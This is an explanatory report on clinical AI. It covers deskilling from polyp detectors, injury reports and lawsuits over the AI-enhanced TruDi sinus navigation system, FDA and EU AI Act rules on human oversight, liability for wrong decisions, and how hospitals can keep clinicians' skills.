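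Doctors worry about losing skill to AI, though more for others than for themselves. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, 88% had some concern about skill loss and 70% worried about current students and residents, but only 28% were concerned about losing their own skills. In Wolters Kluwer's survey, *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. Among 124 endoscopists in the veterans' study, a quarter worried about relying too much on the AI. These figures reflect concern rather than measured skill loss. Doctors may also fail to notice their own decline, because one who misses a polyp usually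 never finds out.

### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. This design would suit a temporary effect better than a lasting one, because a doctor who starts with AI would carry any loss of skill, or anything learned, into the period without it.

A safer design would randomly assign doctors who have never used AI either to start using it or to continue without it for a year or more. Every doctor would do some unaided procedures before the trial, during it, in the first weeks after the AI's removal and again three months later. The doctors who never used AI would show how much skill changes with experience, the season or the mix of patients. The Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies could not separate these changes from the effect of AI. Booking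 staff would allocate patients at random, without knowing which group each doctor was in.

The timing of any loss would help to identify its cause. If detection fell on days without AI but recovered as soon as the software was permanently removed, that would suggest a loss of motivation. If it recovered over weeks, as doctors returned to wider eye movements, that would suggest a change in visual search. A decline that grew over the year and lasted would suggest lack of practice. The researchers would need to record colonoscope withdrawal times and gaze, and to count serrated and advanced lesions as well as adenomas. In a sample of patients, a second doctor could repeat the examination immediately, which would show what the first had missed and remove most of the uncertainty about how many polyps were present.

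If every result were independent, the trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group at each point of comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Results from the same doctor tend to be alike, which raises the number. If 2% of the variation lay between doctors and each doctor performed 100 unaided procedures at each point, each group would need 25 doctors and about 2,450 colonoscopies at each point. Detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many.

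That is easily achievable, given that the veterans' study included 816 doctors. But doctors who have never used AI are becoming harder to find. The Veterans Health Administration has since bought the devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Researchers could still randomly choose doctors there to stop using the AI for several months. This would show whether their unaided performance recovers, but not how much skill they had lost, because measuring that would require a comparison group that had never used AI.

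## Injury reports after AI was added to surgical navigation

A doctor who can still search for polyps unaided may find one the software missed, because the polyp appears on the same video. Sinus surgeons often can't check their navigation software by eye. The carotid arteries and optic nerves lie behind bone, so the surgeon can't see how close an instrument is to them and may depend on the display. Injury reports about one navigation system, TruDi, rose sharply after the company selling it added AI in 2021, and two patients who had strokes have sued. The public evidence does not show whether the AI was responsible.

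### What TruDi calculates and what the surgeon can check

FDA's July 2023 clearance documents for version 3 of TruDi describe how it locates instruments magnetically. A pad generates a magnetic field around the patient's head, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the system calculates the tip's position from that current. Another sensor on the forehead corrects for head movement. After registration, an icon on the patient's CT or MRI scan shows where the tip is. Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2020), which predates the AI launch, describes the same method, so tracking does not depend on the AI features.

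Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced two new features that September. TruSeg segments the scan taken before surgery and labels structures such as the eyes and brain, so that the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument comes near them. TruPath calculates the shortest route that does not cross bone. Acclarent said the package used a machine-learning algorithm but did not say which calculations depended on it.

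According to this description, the AI labels anatomy and helps plan a route but does not locate the instrument. Most of the injury reports, however, allege that TruDi showed instruments in the wrong place. The AI could still have contributed to an injury. A wrong label could prevent an alert or make a dangerous route look safe, and a software update that adds features can introduce a fault elsewhere in the program. Surgeons might also check the instrument's position less often if they expect an alert.

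A surgeon can test the displayed position by touching a visible landmark with the instrument and checking whether the icon moves to the same point on the scan. This should expose a large error, but it doesn't work when blood or a bend in the passage hides the tip. It also can't reveal a wrong label on a structure behind bone. The surgeon can look for labelling errors on the scan before operating, but surgeons using versions before version 3 apparently could not correct a wrong boundary themselves, since FDA's documents list manual editing of the segmentation as new in that version.

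Even a correctly working system is accurate only to within 2 mm for the position of the instrument's tip and 6 degrees for its angle, according to the manual. The bone between the carotid artery and the sphenoid sinus, the deepest of the sinuses, can be thinner than 2 mm.

### The injury reports and the two lawsuits

Reuters' investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) counted reports to FDA about TruDi. In roughly the three years before the AI was added, FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterward, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, which FDA had not confirmed, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, from the nose. In another case, the surgeon punctured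 the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have filed lawsuits in Texas. Erin Ralph had a procedure to widen a sinus opening with a balloon on 23 June 2022, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Erin Ralph* entry. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, and that a clot then formed. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed no sign that the surgeon knew the artery was near. Reuters could not check this because a court order protects the records.

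Donna Fernihough had a similar operation in May 2023 and had a stroke the same day, also after damage to a carotid artery. Fernihough alleges in her suit that Acclarent added AI partly as a marketing tool, despite a warning from the surgeon about unresolved problems, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave that warning. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measured. An error in one label out of five would be alarming, but an 80% overlap between the software's outline of a small structure and an expert's would be less so.

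The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases can't separate the effect of the device from that of surgical technique. The surgeon had also consulted for Acclarent, receiving more than $550,000 from 2014 to 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. The surgeon's lawyer declined to comment to Reuters, citing patient privacy and the litigation.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Integra said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong.

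Before suing Acclarent, Ralph's lawyers asked a court to let them question the company. A Texas appeals court refused in June 2024. The judge's opinion in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) lists the three explanations they wanted to investigate: the surgeon may have been negligent, the specialist monitoring the patient's nerves may have misread the signals or failed to pass them on, or the device may have been defective. The court ruled that Ralph had not shown why the questioning had to happen before a lawsuit, and did not decide which explanation was right. Both suits were continuing when Reuters published its investigation, and no court appears to have ruled since on what caused either injury.

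### Why the rise in reports does not establish a cause

Eight reports in about three years is roughly 2.7 a year, and 100 in about four years is 25 a year, a ninefold rise. The number of reports depends on four things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported × reports per problem

Only the second term measures how safe the system is. If surgeons did three times as many operations with TruDi, hospitals reported twice as large a share of problems, and each problem produced 1.5 times as many reports, the total would also rise ninefold with no change in safety. These multipliers are invented, but the public figures don't rule them out. The figures also don't rule out a real increase in danger, which under-reporting could make look smaller than it was.

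FDA also cautions in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that reports alone cannot establish how common a problem is or what caused it, partly because FDA lacks information on how often a device is used. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report suspected device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the reports can be incomplete, inaccurate or biased. FDA sometimes receives several reports about the same incident.

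TruDi's recalls could also explain some of the reports. In November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments with incorrect calibration. FDA's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* (2021) warns of possible damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve if the surgeon does not detect the error. The lot numbers suggest that the company made these instruments between March 2019 and July 2021, before it launched the AI. A surgeon who used one with the new software could have seen a position error unrelated to the AI. The recall may also have prompted hospitals to report problems they had previously ignored.

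Such faults also occurred well before and well after the launch. RegDataLab (2020) lists a recall that began in March 2019 because some suction instruments showed the tip's orientation incorrectly on the display. FDA's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* (2024) covers another 265 wrongly calibrated instruments, whose displayed tip position could differ from the actual one.

A September 2023 recall is more closely tied to the software. With certain versions, the display showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a software design change and lists leaks of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the skull base as possible results. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed a corrected version. The record does not mention AI, but it shows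 that changes to TruDi's software could cause dangerous position errors. None of these recalls establishes what happened to Ralph or Fernihough.

### What data would allow a judgement

The most basic missing figure is the number of operations. Ten injuries in 10,000 operations would be a rate of 1 in 1,000, while ten in 200,000 would be 1 in 20,000. To compare rates before and after the AI launch, researchers would need monthly totals for each software version and a record of whether the surgeon had the AI features switched on. They would also have to account for the difficulty of the operations, since surgeons may use navigation more when the anatomy is unusual.

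A fair comparison would also need many patients. If 1 in 1,000 operations with the older software led to a serious injury, researchers would need about 23,500 operations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could compare hospitals that updated at different times, because changes in surgical practice or reporting would also affect hospitals that had not yet updated.

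The best evidence about a single injury would be a record of what the surgeon saw. Investigators would want the displayed position of the instrument tip throughout the operation, the registration result, the labels and planned route, and any alerts. They could compare these with the endoscope video and with a later scan showing where the damage was. If the display showed the tip in the wrong place, the cause would be registration, tracking or calibration. If the tip was shown correctly but the software had drawn the artery in the wrong place, the AI would be the more likely cause. If both were right, investigators would examine how the surgeon used the information.

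Such records may not exist for the two Texas operations. FDA's documents describe patient data archiving as new in version 3, which FDA cleared in July 2023, after both strokes. But the 2020 manual describes capturing screenshots and video clips, so some images may survive if the surgical team saved them.

### Reports and recalls involving other AI devices

TruDi is one of many AI devices named in such reports. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices. At least 115 of these reports, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern ordinary faults such as a broken cable, although a hospital that sees a wrong result may not know that software caused it. FDA receives several hundred thousand device reports a year, and AI devices account for well under 1% of them. That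 share can't show whether AI devices are safer than other devices without data on how often hospitals use them.

Some reports describe errors that a clinician might catch. One alleged that Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound, labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. The report did not mention any harm, and the software's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. The person doing the scan can see the fetus on the same screen and may recognise a wrong label.

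At least 16 other reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the episodes and concluded that its device missed only one event, and that some of the others involved problems with how data was displayed. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence than individual reports, because a company has accepted that a product needs correcting. Reuters describes an August 2025 research letter in which researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Testing before sale may have missed faults. But a recall can be a software correction, as with the TruDi curette,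 and companies may find and fix software problems faster than mechanical ones. The numbers do not show how many of the faults were in the AI.

### How FDA reviewed the system

Most new AI devices reach the American market without a trial in patients. Manufacturers instead show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may have no AI. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that this approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective.

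Version 3 of TruDi went through this process, with version 2 as the comparison. The company checked the system's measured positions against those of a highly accurate robot and tested a complete navigation procedure under simulated conditions, where the average error was 1.2 mm. According to FDA's documents, clinical data was not necessary. The documents don't include a figure for how often the software labelled anatomy correctly. A wrong label could mislead a surgeon even if the system located the instrument's tip to within a fraction of a millimetre.

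It is less clear how FDA reviewed the AI before its 2021 launch. The 2023 curette recall lists the affected software under a clearance that FDA (2020) granted on 30 January 2020, 20 months before Acclarent announced the AI. FDA may still have reviewed the AI, since a recall record need not list every relevant decision. The question was unresolved in court in 2024, when Acclarent's lawyer offered Ralph's side a sworn statement about whether FDA had approved the addition.

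The FDA has since lost some of the people best able to examine such software. Current and former staff told Reuters that a unit specialising in AI for medical imaging had grown to about 40 people by early 2025, and that about 15 then left or lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cost-cutting. The unit's scientists had tried to make devices' AI fail under varied clinical conditions and checked whether its performance got worse over time. Another unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its staff of around 30. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled.

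A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes FDA, replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting specialists. The cuts could make future faults harder to catch, but they can't explain the Texas cases, because both operations and the clearance of version 3 happened before the cuts.

### When the display is the surgeon's only guide to location

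TruDi's manual advises surgeons to leave the navigation software and continue with the endoscope alone if accuracy seems affected and removing nearby metal does not help. To follow this advice, the surgeon first has to notice the problem. The system can warn about metal interference by turning the crosshairs yellow or hiding the instrument. But if an instrument is wrongly calibrated, its icon may look normal and appear in the wrong place without any such warning.

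According to the 2021 recall notice, the danger arises when the surgeon does not detect the error. This makes the surgeon the last safeguard, but a surgeon who cannot see the tip has nothing to compare with the display. Experience may help a surgeon sense that something is wrong, but neither skill nor a legal duty to supervise the software makes the tip visible.

An independent check must not share the fault it is meant to detect. A second navigation screen would repeat the error if it used the same registration and calibration. A new scan during the operation could show where the instrument is, and an ultrasound probe that detects blood flow could reveal a nearby artery, though both take time and equipment. Touching a visible landmark is quicker, but the surgeon has to repeat it with every instrument. The faults behind TruDi's recalls affected particular suction instruments and curettes,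 so an accurate check with the separate probe used for registration could still have missed them.

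## What the law requires of human oversight

The TruDi recalls relied on surgeons to notice errors they might have had no way of seeing. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses this problem by requiring companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively, and hospitals to give those people training and authority. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices, and a further reform could remove most of them before they do. American law uses a clinician's ability to check software's advice only to help decide which software the FDA regulates.

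### How a medical device becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act uses existing product law to determine which medical AI is high-risk. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), devices fall into Class I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest to highest risk. Manufacturers can assess most Class I devices themselves. For the higher classes they need a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a product meets the legal requirements. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa or above.

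The European Commission's *Article 6*, part of its online edition of the Act, sets two conditions for this kind of high-risk AI. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. A polyp detector sold as a medical device normally meets both. According to Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI*, AI devices in Class IIa or above are high-risk, while most Class I devices and those that hospitals make for their own use are not. As OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains, the high-risk label adds AI-specific duties but leaves the device's MDR class unchanged.

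The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also cover AI that a company adds to an existing product, for example through a software update. That would matter for a system like TruDi, which was on sale before it had any AI. The draft's examples of malfunction include missed findings, false alarms and outputs that arrive late. An overlay that identifies tissue correctly but lags could therefore count as a safety problem.

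### What the person overseeing the AI must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* places its duties on the company that supplies the AI. The company can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Either way, the system must enable the person overseeing it to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for faults. With a polyp detector, this should include knowing which growths it tends to miss. El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, note that many detectors were trained mostly on adenomas and do worse on sessile serrated lesions. Monitoring can be difficult. In the heart-sound experiment, few people mentioned unprompted that the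 AI had become less reliable.

The system must also enable people to remain aware of automation bias. This is probably the weakest of the five safeguards, because awareness may not change what people do, and wrong advice has misled even physicians trained in AI.

The third requirement is to interpret the system's output correctly. An endoscopist should know, for example, that a detector's box marks a possible lesion, not a diagnosis. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools available but does not require an explanation of each result. That flexibility seems sensible because the evidence on explanations is mixed.

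The person must then be free to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system at all. Ignoring a box on a monitor is easy, but knowing when to ignore it is difficult and depends on the clinician's own skill.

Finally, the person must be able to intervene or stop the system, through a "stop" button or something similar, and leave it in a safe state. For an endoscopy overlay, the safe state is the ordinary video. Completely turning off a headset that shows the room through cameras would hide the patient, so its stop control would have to remove the overlay and keep the camera view.

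Article 14 does not set a time limit for any of this, or a minimum share of errors that people must catch. When AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but there is no equivalent rule for medical AI.

### What hospitals will have to do

A hospital that uses AI under its own authority is a "deployer" under the Act, as is a doctor who does so in private practice. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters as much as skill, because a trainee who needs a consultant's permission to reject the software's label cannot really override it.

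Hospitals must also make sure that any input data they control is suitable for the system. El‐Sayed and colleagues report that polyp software can perform worse when the bowel is poorly cleaned, so this duty could arguably include preparing the patient properly. If a hospital has reason to think the AI presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must also tell staff and their representatives about the system before starting to use it.

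A hospital must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Logs could supply some of the evidence missing from the TruDi cases. But lawsuits can take much longer than six months, and one of those cases was still continuing more than three years after the operation. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could destroy the best evidence before a patient's lawyer asked for it.

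Patients gain little directly from these rules. The duty in Article 26 to inform people about AI-assisted decisions covers a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and policing, not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, points out that the Act's right to an explanation also excludes medical devices. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, but that right would be hard to apply when a doctor checks the system's output.

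The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is the one part of this scheme that already applies to hospitals. It covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Originally, organisations had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, now requires them only to "take measures to support" its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. A short course might satisfy the new wording even if the doctors learned little from it. Article 26 will be stricter, because it will require the people who oversee high-risk AI to have the necessary competence.

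### When the EU rules apply

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, largely because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Rule and type of system | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 4, all AI systems | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
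| Articles 14 and 26, new medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 14 and 26, devices already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| The same older devices, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exception for older devices could cover many devices. If a company sells the first unit of a detector in 2027, it can keep selling the same model after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Private clinics using that model would not have the duties in Article 26 either. For public hospitals, this depends on whether they count as public authorities, which the amended text does not specify. The exception also gives companies a reason to delay major improvements, since a significant redesign would subject the product to the full rules.

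The duties may shrink further before 2028. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the matching parts of the AI Act. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26. Any limit must preserve the overall level of protection.

The Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to revise device law would go much further, moving medical devices from the first of the AI Act's two lists of product laws, Section A, to the second, Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A but not to those in Section B. *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, confirms that the Omnibus left devices in Section A. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that, after the move,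 AI requirements would apply to devices only if the Commission adopted further legislation. On the current wording of the Act, the move would also remove hospitals' direct duties under Article 26. The Council of the European Union reported in 2026 that Parliament hoped to vote on its position in early 2027, so hospitals can't yet be sure what they will have to do in 2028.

### The American exemption for software a clinician can check

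In December 2016, the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software for health professionals has to meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and similar sources.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
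- It supports the professional's decision without driving it.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes from the statute, is the closest to a test of human oversight. Software that recommends a date for a patient's next colonoscopy could qualify for the exemption if it shows the pathology result and the published guideline it used, because the doctor can then check the recommendation in a minute or two and correct it if necessary.

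Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first condition, which software that analyses images fails. Such software therefore normally remains a device, however well its results are explained. There is a practical case for this rule, since neural networks rarely produce reasoning that a doctor could check. A live overlay would probably fail the fourth condition too, because a doctor has no time during a procedure to review the basis for each box.

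FDA issued new guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version. Covington reports that critics, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, thought the earlier version imposed conditions Congress had not written. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They say the agency did not ask for public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size.

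The changes mostly affect software near the boundary of the exemption. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists refined interpretations, practical examples and more enforcement discretion, under which FDA chooses not to apply device rules to some software that technically falls under them. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) predicts that this will allow new kinds of output but describes the overall framework as intact. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight. The guidance makes little difference for image analysis, because Congress set the first condition and FDA cannot remove it.

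Software must be open to independent review if its maker wants to avoid FDA regulation, but an image-analysis device that FDA does regulate need not meet this test. El‐Sayed and colleagues note that FDA reviews safety and effectiveness and does not require the AI to be explainable. An overlay can therefore pass FDA review and reach the American market even if no doctor could explain why a box appeared.

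### A box on live endoscopy video

If the current text does not change, Articles 14 and 26 would require roughly the following for a new detector that draws boxes on colonoscopy video in a European hospital after August 2028. The law does not specify the times during the procedure, so those are inferences from how the work is done.

| Moment | Who acts | What they must be able to do | Time available |
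|---|---|---|---|
| Before the procedure | Manufacturer and hospital | Explain the detector's limits and train the endoscopist | Days or weeks |
| A box appears | Endoscopist | Judge the tissue and reject the box if it is wrong | While the tissue is in view |
| A polyp has no box | Endoscopist | Find it without help | While the polyp is in view |
| The boxes lag or flicker | Endoscopist or assistant | Remove the overlay and keep the video | A second or two, ideally |
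| After a serious incident | Hospital | Report it and preserve the logs | Report immediately, keep logs for at least six months |

In the recordings that Troya and colleagues used, people typically responded about 2.9 seconds after a polyp appeared, or roughly 1.7 seconds after the box marking it appeared. A typical response would therefore come about two seconds before a polyp left view if it was visible for five seconds, but too late if it was visible for only two. These people were pressing a button while watching video, so a doctor who is also steering the endoscope may need longer.

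During a colonoscopy, the doctor can stop, steer back and look again, so a two-second decision can take as long as necessary. A rule that the doctor must be able to override the AI is therefore realistic when the AI marks a polyp. It is much less realistic when the AI leaves a polyp unmarked, because nothing prompts the doctor to go back.

Surgery can leave less time to intervene. An instrument moving at 10 mm per second travels 29 mm in 2.9 seconds, far more than the distance between a sinus and the carotid artery. If an overlay wrongly shows a safe path, the surgeon may doubt it too late for a stop button to help. Effective oversight would have to come earlier, for example by having the surgeon check the overlay against a visible landmark before moving the instrument. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and they would be a good place to address timing.

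In the United States, the same detector needs FDA authorisation because it analyses images. The four-part test does not determine who in the hospital oversees the detector, what training they need, or how quickly they must be able to turn it off.

### Who may be liable for a wrong decision

Neither Article 14 nor the American exemption determines who pays when a patient is injured. According to El‐Sayed and colleagues, patients in the United States and United Kingdom generally have to show that a particular party was at fault, and historically that party has been the clinician. Who is liable depends on the source of the error and on whether the clinician met the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent colleague would have done.

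Suppose classification software labels a precancerous polyp as harmless, and the doctor leaves it in place. The doctor is in a weak legal position if the polyp looked clearly abnormal. If the software regularly mislabels such polyps because its training data was poor, the patient has a stronger claim against the manufacturer. The hospital might share the blame if it ignored earlier reports of the same mistake or did not train the doctor. More than one of them can be at fault, and each has a reason to blame the others.

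Suppose the software correctly labels the polyp as precancerous and the doctor disagrees. El‐Sayed and colleagues give disregarding a correct result as an example of improper use, which suggests the doctor would be responsible. The doctor's best defence would be that the rejection was reasonable at the time, since these systems also raise false alarms. But a saved video showing the warning could look damning to a judge who already knows that the patient developed cancer. Doctors who fear this might remove anything the software marks, including harmless growths.

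When the software gives false reassurance, the doctor is still likely to be responsible. El‐Sayed and colleagues discuss a system that confirms that an examination of the upper digestive tract is complete when the doctor has missed disease. They expect the endoscopist to remain responsible because the software only assists. The Japan Gastroenterological Endoscopy Society takes the same view of current AI.

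A doctor who decides not to use a polyp detector at all probably faces less legal risk, because it would be hard to argue that every competent doctor uses one when professional advice conflicts. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends the detectors, a guideline in the BMJ recommends against them, and the American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation.

Responsibility should move towards manufacturers as software takes over more of the decision. El‐Sayed and colleagues suggest that companies selling autonomous systems may need malpractice insurance, and cite Digital Diagnostics, whose software screens for diabetic eye disease, as an example. Sweden and New Zealand avoid part of the problem with no-fault schemes, which can compensate patients without proof that any individual was to blame. These schemes help patients sooner, but the hospital still has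 to find out what went wrong.

### Whether oversight duties shift blame onto clinicians

There is a serious argument that putting a human in charge mainly protects the company and the hospital. The clinician's name is on the decision, so the clinician takes the blame when the AI fails, even if nobody could realistically have caught the error, as when a sinus surgeon cannot see the tip of an instrument. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, which may be a subtler example, readers using AI found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed than they did when reading alone. If that result holds more widely, AI makes people worse at finding the errors they are supposed to catch.

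The AI Act places its duties on those who control the conditions of work. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to make effective oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the hospital to provide training, authority and support. A clinician who lacked these could point to a failure by the manufacturer or the hospital. Manufacturers may also find it hard to avoid responsibility by relying on a warning to inspect the whole bowel, because Article 14 covers foreseeable misuse. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this includes misuse resulting from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Waiting for the AI's boxes to appear, instead of inspecting the whole bowel, is arguably behaviour of this kind.

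Clinicians can't hand over all responsibility. In the Imperial simulation, doctors stopped most of the unsafe recommendations themselves, so human checks catch some dangerous errors. If doctors had no responsibility for accepting bad advice, they would have less reason to look for it.

The reply is persuasive about how the EU rules should work, but those rules offer clinicians little protection today. The main duties will not apply before August 2028 and may not cover many older devices, and the pending reform could remove them. Even if the duties do apply, national courts would decide how much a breach by a manufacturer or hospital helps a doctor facing a negligence claim. American doctors cannot rely on these articles when treating patients in the United States. El‐Sayed and colleagues report that recent developments there place more responsibility on clinicians, who must make "reasonable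 efforts" to identify and reduce bias in the algorithms they use.

Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system would protect clinicians more if someone tested whether they can. A manufacturer could be asked to show how often trained users, working at normal speed, catch the system's errors, including lesions it fails to mark. If most users missed these errors, a stop button and a written warning about automation bias would be poor evidence that people can oversee the device effectively.

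## How hospitals can keep clinical judgement and skill in use

Even if a manufacturer could show that trained users catch most of its system's errors, a hospital would still have to make sure its own staff could catch them years later. Professional societies, educators and hospital leaders have suggested many ways to do this, most of them based on expert opinion and several borrowed from aviation.

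### What a clinician needs in order to catch an error

Oversight works only if the clinician has a source of information independent of the AI, enough time to use it, the authority to overrule the software, and the skill to notice a mistake. If each were present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would be present in only about 66%.

An overlay can undermine all of these measures. On a colonoscopy monitor, the doctor can compare the box the AI draws with the tissue inside it, but a sinus surgeon working near an artery hidden by bone often can't check the overlay this way. An overlay that covers tissue can also hide the evidence that it is wrong.

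In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) notes that clinicians may have little chance to question an AI's reasoning during a time-critical procedure, especially before a step that is hard to reverse. The time they have to question it also depends on staffing. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, says that people are "terrible at vigilance" and that there aren't enough of them anyway. Adusumalli concludes that hospitals can't keep relying on a human in the loop as their main protection.

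Clinicians can lose the authority to overrule the software in practice, even if no one takes it away. A trainee may see that a label is wrong but hesitate to contradict both the software and a consultant who trusts it. Paperwork can also make accepting the software's marks easier than rejecting them, if the hospital asks for a written reason only when a doctor rejects one.

Daily use of the AI might erode a clinician's skill, and the clinician may not notice. Greengrass therefore also wants systems designed so that an unnoticed error does limited harm. A wrong suggestion should not be able to rule out other diagnoses or trigger treatment by itself, and nobody should treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a disease is absent. Greengrass was writing about diagnostic reasoning and excluded procedures and purely visual tasks, but the point about missing alerts applies just as well to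 a polyp that the AI has not marked with a box.

### Recording a finding before seeing the AI's

The most common advice is to think first and look at the AI afterwards. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026), an editorial by two surgeons in New Delhi, recommends that trainees reach a conclusion alone before seeing the AI's recommendation, then explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. The editorial argues that a trainee who disagrees with the software for good reasons may be more competent than one who agrees without knowing why.

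For a stored scan, hospitals can easily have the radiologist enter a provisional finding before the software shows its own. Trials have not shown that this order raises average accuracy, but it may make people less likely to defer to the AI.

Each provisional finding is also a record of unaided work. A radiologist who reads 3,000 scans a year this way produces 3,000 unaided readings, and every patient still gets the AI's help. The hospital can compare those readings with biopsies and later scans. The readings might understate the radiologist's skill, since someone who knows the AI will check the scan next may search it less carefully.

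Live colonoscopy doesn't leave time for a doctor to record a provisional finding before the software flags a polyp, so the unit has to turn the software off to measure how well the doctor finds polyps unaided.

### Procedures with the AI off

Vaishya and Vaish propose regular "AI-off" assessments for trainees and compare this with aviation, where the US regulator tells airlines to maintain pilots' manual flying skills. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a similar comparison in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Airline pilots have to pass simulator tests every six months, and Wachter suggests that AI tools could periodically test or coach their users instead of only giving answers.

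In an endoscopy unit, booking staff could assign some lists to be done without AI. Doctors shouldn't choose the patients themselves, because they might pick the easy cases. The unit would then record each doctor's results with and without AI.

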